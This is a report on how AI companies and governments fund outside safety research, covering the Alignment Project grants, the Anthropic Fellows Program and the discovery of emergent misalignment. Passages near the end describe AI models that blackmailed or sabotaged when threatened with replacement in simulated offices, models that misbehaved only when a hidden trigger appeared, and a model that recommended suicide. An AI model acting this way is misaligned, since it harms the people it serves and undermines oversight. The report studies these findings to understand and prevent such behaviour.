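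According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, researchers at any university, nonprofit or company in the world could apply. They first had six weeks, until 10 September, to send a short expression of interest. AISI judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, original and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. "Actionable" included how well the research fitted the needs of industry or regulators. AISI scheduled one week to decide who would go further.

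Each shortlisted team then spent four weeks with a "research sponsor", an expert whom AISI assigned to help improve the proposal. An economics professor who knew little about AI could learn from the sponsor which version of the problem mattered to people in the field. The sponsor could also steer the project towards AISI's own interests. AISI kept sponsors off the final assessment panel, so they did not score proposals they had helped to write.

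UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, had expert reviewers and a moderation board assess them, and funded 60, or about 7.5% of all applications and nearly 60% of the shortlist. AISI had hoped to tell applicants by mid-November and announced the awards in February 2026. By then total funding had grown to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project.

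Researchers who won government money had to accept AISI's non-negotiable standard contract. AISI pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported on its milestones, and reviews a final report to check that the team did what it promised. A company would hold these powers in a sponsored research agreement. Because a government agency holds them instead, a company that disliked an interim result could not withhold the researcher's payment.

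Other funders in the coalition could use their own contracts. For example, Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reported that two of its researchers were among four Canadians whose projects received money through a programme of CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Alignment Project grants therefore come from several funders, and the contractual protections for researchers may differ between them.

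### Company money in the Alignment Project

OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), about 21% of the total and enough for 12 average grants. Its contribution made up nearly half of the £12 million that AISI added between the launch and the awards. The original £15 million would have funded about 33 average grants, so the later donors greatly increased the number of projects funded.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not "influence the existing process" of selection and only lets the fund support more projects that have already passed review. AISI's rules appear to allow funders more influence. Each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria", and AISI makes the final decisions based on this review.

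The two statements are probably compatible. OpenAI joined after the expressions of interest were in, and by its own account AISI already had a large pool of reviewed proposals. OpenAI's money seems to have funded proposals further down a ranking that others had made. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had been in the coalition since the launch. The rules allowed them to score applications, but AISI has not said whether they did. OpenAI could have the same right in any later round unless AISI changes the rules or OpenAI waives it.

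The advisory board also brings funders and researchers together. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists seven members, including Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind; Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024; and Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit, LawZero, won one of the 60 grants, for an AI system designed to be safe from the start.

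The British government describes the board as leading the project, although AISI credits the selection to the expert reviewers and the moderation board. In its account of the selection, AISI does not explain how it handled Bengio's two roles. He is one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and LawZero might have won under any process. Few people understand alignment well enough to judge proposals, and many of them work for a company, advise one or want a grant themselves. A government has to choose its reviewers from the same small group as a company would.

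The other companies' contributions are harder to measure. In its original notice, *The Alignment Project*, the UK government promised researchers dedicated computing resources from AWS. Recipients can also get credits for using AI models, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, but AISI doesn't say which company provides them. The government mentions "additional support" from Microsoft without saying whether it is money or computing power, and lists Anthropic as a supporter without further detail. Outsiders can therefore calculate OpenAI's share of the fund but not the companies' combined share.

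The government also has its own interests. When it announced the awards, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that people must trust AI before Britain can "unlock the full power" of it, and presented alignment research as a way to build that trust. His ministry is more independent of OpenAI than OpenAI's own staff are, but because it wants more people to use AI, it has reasons to prefer research that promises solutions.

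The February announcement promised a second round that summer, and in March UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect one. By August, AISI was telling applicants that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. AISI describes the £27 million as awarded in the first round, so a second would have needed new money. Researchers who had prepared proposals for the second round could not submit them that summer, and first-round teams can't count on a second grant to finish their work.

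### Two university projects

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project that applies mechanism design to AI. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that works backwards from a desired outcome to the rules that would produce it. For example, an auctioneer who wants bidders to reveal what a painting is worth to them can charge the highest bidder the second-highest bid, which removes the reason to bid less than their true value. Bergemann and Morris want similar rules for AI systems that may pursue goals their users don't share.

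One part of their project concerns how a system's behaviour adapts to a user's preferences over time. The other concerns memory, which a developer can control in an AI system but an employer can't control in a human worker. An agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test may learn to recognise tests if it remembers earlier ones. If the developer erases its memory after each task, it has less information for telling tests from real tasks, and behaving well all the time may become the safer policy. But erasing its memory could also make the agent worse at its job, since it would forget what the user wants. The economists hope to describe such trade-offs between safety and capability in general terms.

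Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford study how AI systems learn. Developers train a neural network with an optimiser, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The process is like a ball rolling through a landscape in which height represents error. Most optimisers behave as if there were friction, so the ball loses energy and settles in a valley. The landscape of a large network has many valleys, and developers can't easily predict where the ball will settle. Two networks could make equally few errors in training and still behave differently afterwards.

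Silverstein and her colleague G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball conserves its energy and keeps moving. The time it spends in each part of the landscape follows a probability distribution that researchers can calculate in advance. The Stanford team plans to test the method on larger models and find out whether it gives developers practical control, such as steering training away from simple but misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones.

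AISI described both projects as plans in February 2026. Its grants last one year by default and some last two, so most final reports will not be due before 2027. Both teams are doing work that a company under commercial pressure might not start. The economists need little computing power, but the Stanford team needs considerably more and could use the cloud credits to try its method at a scale that few university laboratories can afford. If the method works, every developer could use it, including those that did not help fund the research.

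### The multi-agent safety fund and the children's research pledge

In June 2026, Google DeepMind and three partners announced up to $10 million for research on what happens when many AI agents with different owners interact. The partners were Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, supported the fund. A shopping agent and a sales agent may each be safe alone, but thousands of them could collude on prices or set off a sudden crash. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) calls for realistic test environments, studies of how groups of agents behave, secure ways for agents to identify themselves and make commitments, and ways to oversee them. Researchers could apply until 8 August for up to $1 million each, and the funders planned to announce the awards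 in the autumn. Schmidt Sciences runs the application process, so applicants deal with a philanthropy rather than with Google. The research agenda, however, draws on the funders' own work. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, three papers from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation itself inspired the call.

In November 2026, OpenAI pledged $2 million to the scientific network of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI, which brings together governments, UN agencies, technology companies and child welfare experts, according to Global Issues' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026). The money supports shared tools for measuring AI's risks and opportunities for children. OpenAI also signed the coalition's charter, which contains safeguards for the independence of the research. In *Supporting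 research on AI and children’s safety*, OpenAI says that the research teams keep control of their conclusions and that findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. These terms address the obvious concern that a sponsor will bury an unwelcome result, but they don't settle who picks the teams. Measurement tools can also shape later findings, because studies that use them will miss any harm the tools don't measure.

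### What a company at arm's length can learn

Two months before the children's pledge, OpenAI had offered $5 million for research on how AI affects teenagers, on very different terms. According to OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026), the company's own experts and advisers choose the projects. One criterion is how well a project complements OpenAI's internal research agenda, and studies of ChatGPT may get preference. Recipients must send OpenAI an update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings where appropriate, and a final report later. OpenAI encourages them to publish but does not require it. The company does ask reviewers to consider whether a project can produce trustworthy findings, favourable to AI companies or not.

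These terms suit a company that wants to hear of new risks quickly. If a team finds in January that a chatbot makes lonely teenagers lonelier, OpenAI could know by March, perhaps a year before a journal publishes the paper. The public might never know, because the team has no duty to publish. Alignment Project teams send their progress reports to AISI or another funder in the coalition, and the published rules give the companies no right to see a paper early. OpenAI would probably read the Stanford team's results when everyone else does, unless it was in touch with the researchers.

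Reading proposals is another way to learn about research early, and it may be the better one. Scientists who apply for a grant describe unpublished ideas and say which problems they think others have neglected. For its mental health grants, OpenAI's panel read more than 1,000 proposals about the possible harms and benefits of products like its own, and the company did not fund most of them. The Frontier Model Forum now runs a fund that received over 100 proposals in its last open round. The companies in the Alignment Project are allowed to score applications, and a company that did so would learn what researchers are planning at least a year before the papers appear. It would also influence which projects are selected, which the arm's-length design is meant to prevent.

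An early look at some research has little value. OpenAI says it supports the Alignment Project because companies have no advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry, and because the field needs ideas that would still matter if today's methods stopped working. This is a quite convincing case for variety. A company that funds an economist's theory of memory loses almost nothing by waiting for the paper. The Alignment Project is also aimed more at finding remedies for misaligned AI than at finding unknown dangers, so it was never likely to give much early warning. The information argument fits the AI Safety Fund better, which pays people to test models already on sale.

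Arm's-length selection does not stop a funder from choosing which subjects to support. The AI Safety Fund's open calls covered biological and cyber threats, agents and synthetic content, while the Alignment Project covers misaligned systems. These are serious dangers, and the companies have an interest in solving them. None of these themes covers whether the companies keep their safety promises or how AI affects wages, so researchers with those questions have to seek funding elsewhere.

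The fund also cannot make a company give again. OpenAI could decline to renew its £5.6 million without criticising a single project, and the fund would lose about a fifth of its budget. This threat is weaker than the one Facebook reportedly held over the Munich institute, because other donors would remain and no individual researcher would know whose work had displeased the company. But the sums are small enough for a company to drop them without much thought. *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn's report for the technology site DIGIT, describes the whole £27 million as "a rounding error" beside the trillions going into AI development.

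The pooled funds' grants are large enough to answer part of the grantwashing complaint. The Alignment Project's average award is worth about $600,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used, close to the mental health institute's median, and the AI Safety Fund's is about $455,000. To make funding steadier, Matias and Epps take up a proposal by the social scientist Alondra Nelson. It is based on the Human Genome Project, whose leaders set aside 3–5% of the annual research budget for work on ethical, legal and social questions. If AI companies committed the same share of their research budgets to independent safety science, the funding would grow along with the technology. The companies would still need to let others choose the research themes and, for many questions about users, give researchers the data.

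## Internships, doctoral funding and the Anthropic Fellows Program

Much of what researchers know never reaches a paper, such as the settings that made a method work or odd results that worried them but were too uncertain to publish. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None got one to work from written sources alone, and every team that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one.

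Internships and fellowships spread this kind of knowledge because people carry it between universities and companies. A doctoral student who joins a company for the summer may describe an attack on chatbots that almost worked, and may learn from engineers which faults they can't explain. Back at the university, the student can choose a better thesis topic, even if a confidentiality agreement prevents them from saying why. The company gains in the way the information argument predicts, and also finds out whether it wants to hire the student. If it does hire them, the university loses the student and what they know.

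### How the Anthropic Fellows Program works

Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in December 2024 as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would work full-time on AI safety for six months. It wanted to help "mid-career technical professionals" move into the field and did not design the program mainly for students, though it accepted people with coursework if they could still spend 40 hours a week on research. By autumn 2026 more than 200 fellows had taken part, and the terms had changed several times.

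| Start of cohort | Length | Weekly stipend | Research budget per fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Six months | $2,100 | About $10,000 a month |
| October 2025 | Two months, with a possible four more | $2,100 | Amount not stated |
| May and July 2026 | Four months | $3,850 | About $15,000 a month |
| January 2027 | Four months | $4,615 (economics and policy track) | About $15,000 a month |

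The Anthropic Fellows Program stipend has more than doubled in two years. At the January 2027 rate, a fellow earns in eight weeks what the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship paid a student in all of 2025.

Applicants need no doctorate, publications or experience in machine learning, but for most tracks they must program well in Python. They must also have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows. In 2025, Anthropic selected fellows with a 90-minute coding test, interviews and a five-hour research exercise. Constellation, which runs the fellows' workspace in Berkeley, now manages applications.

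Each fellow chooses a project from ideas pitched by Anthropic's researchers and develops it with a mentor. This limits fellows to questions that already interest the company. At launch, mentors held weekly research meetings with fellows and answered their questions on Slack. Fellows and mentors are most likely to share unwritten knowledge with each other in these conversations.

Fellows are not Anthropic employees, and an outside firm employed those in the October 2025 cohort. Fellows mostly use public AI models and open-source software, which limits what they can learn about unreleased systems but lets other researchers repeat much of their work. Publication should also be easier because there is less confidential material to remove.

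Fellows are meant to produce public work, usually a paper. However, Anthropic does not specify in its advertisements who owns a fellow's code or inventions, or whether the company may delay a paper. Sponsored research agreements are most explicit on these points. A fellow who disagreed with a mentor about publication would have to rely on a separate contract or on the company's goodwill.

When advertising its May and July 2026 fellowship cohorts, Anthropic reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time job offer. It now says that over 65% have published work from their fellowship and over 35% have joined the company to work on safety. The two sets of figures measure different things, since some people decline offers and some papers take months to appear. If the later percentages apply to all 200 fellows, about 130 have published and 70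 have joined Anthropic.

The programme has also expanded beyond AI risk research. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026), a report for the technology site Built In, lists five tracks: safety, security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and research on it can make models more capable as well as safer. Anthropic does not break down its publication and hiring figures by track.

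### A finding about blackmail

One of the programme's best-known findings concerns agentic misalignment, in which an AI system working on its own harms the people it works for, either to reach a goal or to protect itself. Fellows tested 16 leading models from several companies in a simulated business where each model could send emails and read sensitive information. They gave each model a reason to misbehave, either the threat of replacement or a goal that conflicted with what the business wanted. Models from across the industry, including Anthropic's Claude, sometimes responded with harmful actions such as blackmail. The people and events were fictional, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would do this in a real office.

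Anthropic looked for the cause of this result and changed its training, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether some part of the training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, but concluded that the main problem was a gap in the safety training. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model could talk but not act. When a test gave the model an email account and placed it in an office conflict, it seemed to fall back on how AI behaves in the fiction it was trained on.

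The team tried several fixes on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often the model misbehaved, on average, in three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Without any fix, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this training it fell to about 1%.

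Kutasov and colleagues matched the best earlier result with about a twenty-eighth of the training text by using a different kind of example. Each example is a conversation in which a user facing the dilemma asks for advice and the AI answers carefully. Because these conversations look nothing like the tests, the improvement is also more likely to carry over to untested situations. In another experiment, the team trained a model on stories about AIs that act well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how it wants Claude to behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

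According to Kutasov and colleagues, these methods and other improvements have made Claude models substantially better aligned since Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic also tests for the problem before release. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for one of its smaller models, has a section on an "agentic misalignment suite". The company therefore acted on what it had learned, the part of the information argument that usually lacks evidence.

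Anthropic may not have first learned of the problem from the fellows. Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment the company assessed during training, and agentic misalignment was among the faults that surfaced. The fellows' main contribution, still a valuable one, was probably to study the behaviour systematically, show that competitors' models shared it and help make it measurable for researchers.

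Good test scores can also be misleading. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios that resembled the tests. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

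*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more failures in leading models: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. Aengus Lynch did this work as a fellow and has since moved to Theorem. His co-authors include researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, so people outside the company knew of the problems as soon as its staff did.

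Other fellows' work has gone into Anthropic's products more directly. One fellow developed a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, after seeing only a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this method a key component of the protections it applies to models that might help people cause serious harm.

Fellows also bring knowledge with them. As a fellow, Minh Le worked on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. For example, when a model with a preference for owls generates lists of numbers, a second model trained on those lists develops the same preference. The effect occurs only when both started from the same base model. Le also co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*, a study of how training data changes a model's character in unexpected ways. Someone who had spent months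 on the subliminal learning experiments would know many things about such data that didn't fit into the paper.

### An internship at a company laboratory

An ordinary internship for a doctoral student is shorter than an Anthropic fellowship. At Microsoft Research, it typically lasts about 12 weeks. The student applies to a particular team, which usually has a project in mind, and can shape the details with a supervisor. Interns may work with internal data and software that an Anthropic fellow would not normally see. In exchange, the company usually owns the code and any inventions, and the student agrees to keep its confidential information private after leaving.

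Research done on these terms can still be useful outside the company. Kenneth Holstein, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, interned with a Microsoft Research group that studies the social effects of AI. With researchers from the group, he interviewed 35 people who build AI products at various companies and surveyed another 267. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reported that academics had mostly tried to correct biased algorithms, while product teams more often wanted help collecting better data. Holstein took this knowledge back to Carnegie Mellon, where he later became a professor.

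The project suited an internship because it did not involve the company's secrets. An intern who found a serious fault in an unreleased product would be in a much weaker position, because the company would hear of it at once and the student would need permission to tell anyone else. Large laboratories normally require internal approval before a paper is published, and approval can be slow. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. Current and former staff described more layers of checks and a six-month hold on "strategic" papers about generative AI. They also said the company had become more reluctant to publish results that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models.

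A student on a three-month internship would be back at the university well before such a hold ended. If the work was meant to be a thesis chapter, the delay could postpone the degree. Students can protect themselves by agreeing in writing, before they start, which results they may use in a thesis. They can usually keep the skills, contacts and better sense of which problems matter in practice, but not the data or the code. That may be a problem in AI risk research, because other scientists need the evidence more than they need the student's improved judgement.

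### A doctoral fellowship at the University of Virginia

A company can avoid many of these problems by paying for a student who stays at the university. In October 2026, Mace AI, a small security company, announced that it would fund a doctoral student in Chirag Agarwal's laboratory at the University of Virginia. The student will work on interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their decisions, and on related safety questions. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) describes the money as a renewable gift for the 2026–27 academic year. Neither side has announced the amount.

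Mace AI attacks its customers' AI agents the way a hacker would, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Greg Frank, told an interviewer that universities like Virginia produce ideas beyond anything the company could do alone. Mace AI (2026) gives another reason for working with universities, which is that people outside a company should be able to check its methods for judging whether AI is safe.

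The second reason is that a company selling safety tests needs customers to believe the tests work, and a method that academics have examined in public is easier to trust. The company gets this benefit even if it doesn't hear about the findings first. Frank also raised the research question of how to measure harm that several agents cause together, which is close to the theme of Google DeepMind's multi-agent fund. An answer would help Mace AI even if its competitors read it on the same day.

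The company gets publicity too, and announced the gift on its website next to an invitation to potential customers. But it appears to have little control over the research. Neither announcement mentions a right to review papers, a list of deliverables or a period of work at the company, and the student's supervisor is a professor. Mace AI also doesn't train frontier models, so an unwelcome discovery about one would probably help its business.

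The main weakness is that the announced gift covers only one year, while a doctorate in the United States usually takes five or more. A student who depends on renewal has some reason to keep the company happy, unless the university promises to replace the funding if it ends. The arrangement may also transfer less unwritten knowledge than an internship, because it doesn't require people to work together in person for months. How much Mace AI learns will depend on how often Frank and his colleagues talk to the laboratory. The fellowship has barely begun, so there are no results to judge yet.

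### Recruitment and the loss of independent researchers

Critics can reasonably object that these schemes do more to recruit researchers than to produce knowledge about AI risk, and that they draw away people who could have scrutinized the companies from outside. Anthropic's advertisements support the first objection. In 2025 the company told applicants that it was looking for people interested in a full-time role there, and that outside collaborations had given its teams "substantial evidence that someone might be a good hire". A four-month trial is a much better test of a researcher than an interview, and it would be worth the money to a company even if it learned nothing about risk from it.

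The second half of the objection also has support. According to the 2024 edition of Stanford's AI Index, 71% of the people who earned AI doctorates in the United States and Canada in 2022 took jobs in industry, and 20% stayed in academia. In 2011, about 41% went to each. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that companies had also increased their hiring of AI faculty eightfold since 2006.

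Pay has risen since then. Rumage reports that some companies have offered leading researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a residency of six weeks to six months for experienced people, including professors in quantitative subjects, with pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It is for people who want to move into AI research full-time, at Anthropic or elsewhere, so professors who take part may not return to their universities.

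The competition now extends beyond computer science. Anthropic's October 2026 advertisement, *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, offers $100,000 to $167,000 for four months to people who have or are completing doctorates in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy or law. Unlike the original fellows, they will use the company's internal tools, and much of their work will be designing tests and training tasks that improve Claude's reasoning in their fields. The advertisement does not list publishing a paper as a goal. The job pays some of the outsiders best able to judge AI's effects on society, including experts in law and economics, to improve the company's product.

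Companies and their defenders can argue that many fellows would otherwise have had no post in the field. This is plausible for the Anthropic programme, which has taken people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity, some of them without a doctorate. A university loses no researcher when an engineer leaves a bank to study AI safety. But the programme also attracts people at the point when they might have started a doctorate. In September 2026 the careers office of the University of Southern California's engineering school promoted it to "recent or soon-to-be graduates" (USC Viterbi, *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, 2026).

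Anthropic has not published a comparison between the later careers of fellows and those of applicants who narrowly missed a place, which would be needed to find out how many careers the programme changed. It says it has helped many fellows to work on safety at other organisations, but gives no figure for those who went to universities.

Nearly all interns return to their universities in the short run because they have a degree to finish, but independent research depends on where they work afterwards. The AI Index found that the share of new AI faculty in the United States and Canada who came from industry fell from 13% in 2019 to 7% in 2022. These figures understate the return of knowledge to universities because they exclude former interns who went straight from a doctorate to a professorship, as many academics have done. They still suggest that few people who take a company job come back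 to teach.

Joint appointments and long leaves are meant to solve this by letting researchers belong to both places. Roger Grosse has been a professor at the University of Toronto while doing research at Anthropic. His Toronto colleague David Duvenaud led a team at Anthropic during an extended sabbatical and worked on tests of whether AI models could secretly undermine human oversight. After he returned, he co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could gradually lose control of society as AI takes over their economic and political roles. Samuel Bowman of New York University also went to Anthropic on sabbatical in 2022 and was still there in summer 2026, when he co-wrote the follow-up study with Lynch.

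Individual cases like these can't show which outcome is more common, and nobody seems to keep a count. Even a professor who keeps both posts has less time for students and can't freely discuss everything they learn at the company. If the company also pays most of their income, they have a conflict of interest whenever they comment on its products.

The prospect of a job could affect fellows' research in the same way, since those hoping for an offer have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. The published work is somewhat reassuring. The blackmail study covered Claude as well as its competitors. In another project, Judy Hanwen Shen and the Anthropic researcher Alex Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a task with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) recounts that those who had used AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it and had not finished the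 task significantly faster. This result was inconvenient for Anthropic, which earns much of its money from tools for programmers. However, mentors propose the projects, so fellows will probably not study questions that no mentor wants to ask.

A four-month fellowship in mid-2026 cost Anthropic about $127,000, including computing but not benefits or the mentor's time. The same amount would cover a doctoral student's stipend, though not tuition, for more than three years at the National Science Foundation's 2025 rate. A company that mainly wanted more independent researchers could fund doctoral students instead. The student would have less computing power and much less contact with Anthropic's researchers, but would still be at a university when the funding ended.

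## Company models and computing credits in the discovery of emergent misalignment

Researchers outside a frontier AI company can experiment on its models if the company sells or gives them the right kind of access. In February 2025, a group of outside researchers used OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service to discover emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow job badly starts to give malicious answers about unrelated things. OpenAI then looked for the cause inside the model. This is an unusually direct test of the information argument, because both the outside researchers and the company published what they did.

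### A model trained to write insecure code

Emergent misalignment was discovered partly by accident. Jan Betley and Owain Evans of Truthful AI, a small research group in Berkeley, had been working with colleagues to find out whether fine-tuned models can describe their own behaviour. A model they had trained to write insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned, which made them wonder what else had changed. The team that investigated included researchers from University College London, the University of Toronto, Warsaw University of Technology, the UK AI Security Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit.

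For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues used about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They adapted the examples from a dataset that Anthropic researchers and their collaborators had made for an earlier study. They uploaded the examples to OpenAI, whose service used them to train a copy of GPT-4o, then one of the company's leading models. The team could query the trained model, but it stayed on OpenAI's computers.

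The team then asked the model questions unrelated to code. Some of the answers praised Nazis or recommended that AI enslave people. Boing Boing (2025) reported on 26 February that the message "hey I feel bored" could produce dangerous suggestions with no explanation of the risks. The model gave troubling answers to non-coding questions about 20% of the time, according to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*. That figure comes from a few questions the team had selected, and the rate was about 6% on a larger set it had fixed in advance. Ordinary GPT-4o almost never answered this way.

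A copy of GPT-4o fine-tuned on secure code stayed well behaved, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect. Insecure code alone did not cause it either, because when the team kept the same code but rewrote the requests so that the user wanted insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the trained model gave almost no misaligned answers. Unlike an ordinary jailbroken model, the insecure-code model still refused many harmful requests, but it gave malicious answers that nobody had asked for.

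In another experiment, the team trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The model then gave malicious answers on other subjects only when the trigger was present, so a safety test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

Experts the team surveyed before publication had not predicted the result. People would naturally describe the training as teaching a model to write bad code and the outcome as making it evil, but the first description gives no reason to expect the second. Evans wrote at the time that the team could not fully explain the result.

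In their acknowledgements, Betley and colleagues thank OpenAI for credits from its Researcher Access Program but do not give the amount. The amount need not have been large, because OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens, or word fragments, to fine-tune GPT-4o. If the examples averaged 300 tokens, one training run cost about $45. Repeating the training several times and collecting thousands of answers added to the cost, but many university departments could have afforded it. OpenAI contributed more by letting outsiders fine-tune one of its best models. The team also found a weaker version of the effect in a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so they might have made the discovery without OpenAI's help, though the effect would have been easier to overlook.

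### What OpenAI found inside GPT-4o

OpenAI published its own study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, on 18 June 2025, less than four months after the discovery. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first tested how widely the effect occurred. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each type of answer. Wrong answers on any subject made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and correct ones did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice answered "Rob a bank". Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

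The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They showed the model no bad examples and only rewarded it for wrong answers. A reward carries far less information than a written example, so the researchers suspected that the training drew on something the model had already learned.

They used a sparse autoencoder to find it. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to break these lists into patterns, called features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

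The autoencoder had 2.1 million features. Wang and his OpenAI colleagues measured how active each one was on 44 test questions before and after the bad training, and picked 1,000 that had become more active. They added each of these to the activations of ordinary GPT-4o to see which caused misbehaviour, and narrowed the list to ten.

The most powerful feature was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, such as quotations from war criminals and fictional villains. The researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned copies reduced their bad behaviour. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm.

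The researchers propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character while learning to predict text from the internet. Training on bad code or bad advice strengthens the characters likely to produce it, along with their other habits. This would fit the classroom experiment, since a decent character might write insecure code for a teacher.

Retraining on just 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to zero, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025). Retraining on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, however, some bad behaviours did not fully return to normal, and Wang and colleagues warn that light retraining may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

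They also found that developers could monitor the toxic persona feature to detect bad training data before the model's answers revealed a problem. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Broad misalignment appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

During this work, the OpenAI researchers discovered a fault in a version of GPT-4o without safety training that the company keeps for internal tests. In about 3.5% of its answers to the test questions, the model recommended suicide, with instructions, to someone with an ordinary problem. OpenAI did not offer this version to the public, but a company would want to know about such a fault.

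### Replications outside OpenAI

Other researchers soon confirmed and extended the original result. In a talk titled *Emergent Misalignment*, which the nonprofit FAR.AI published on 23 April, Evans (2025) reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had released nine days earlier. By June, Edward Turner and colleagues had produced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. One of their models, with 14 billion parameters, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and hardly ever wrote nonsense. Anna Soligo and colleagues found a single direction in such a model's activations that could switch the misalignment on and off. OpenAI's similar finding came at about the same time. *Nature* published a version of the original paper in January 2026.

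A University of Bonn team later tested OpenAI's explanation on four open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*). The team found that bad training strengthened features connected with jailbreaks, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those connected with safety and the assistant role. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

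OpenAI's follow-up paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, also found that some features become less active after bad training, and that reactivating them can re-align the model. Emergent misalignment therefore involves the loss of good patterns as well as the growth of bad ones.

The practical danger is less certain. Most of the experiments used deliberately wrong answers written by a model. When Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on real people's mistakes in mathematics and code, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned as long as the model remained coherent. Models that learned to cheat on programming tests also scored zero on the main misalignment test, although they became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. A developer is thus unlikely to create an overtly malicious model by accident, but could create one with less obvious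 problems.

### How far the discovery supports the information argument

The discovery is good evidence that outsiders find risks a company would miss or find later. OpenAI had built GPT-4o, ran the fine-tuning service and employed people to look for faults, yet its researchers credit Betley and colleagues with the discovery. A company that trains a model to write code has little reason to test it afterwards on unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Someone at OpenAI might well have noticed the effect eventually, though, since a few thousand examples are enough to produce it.

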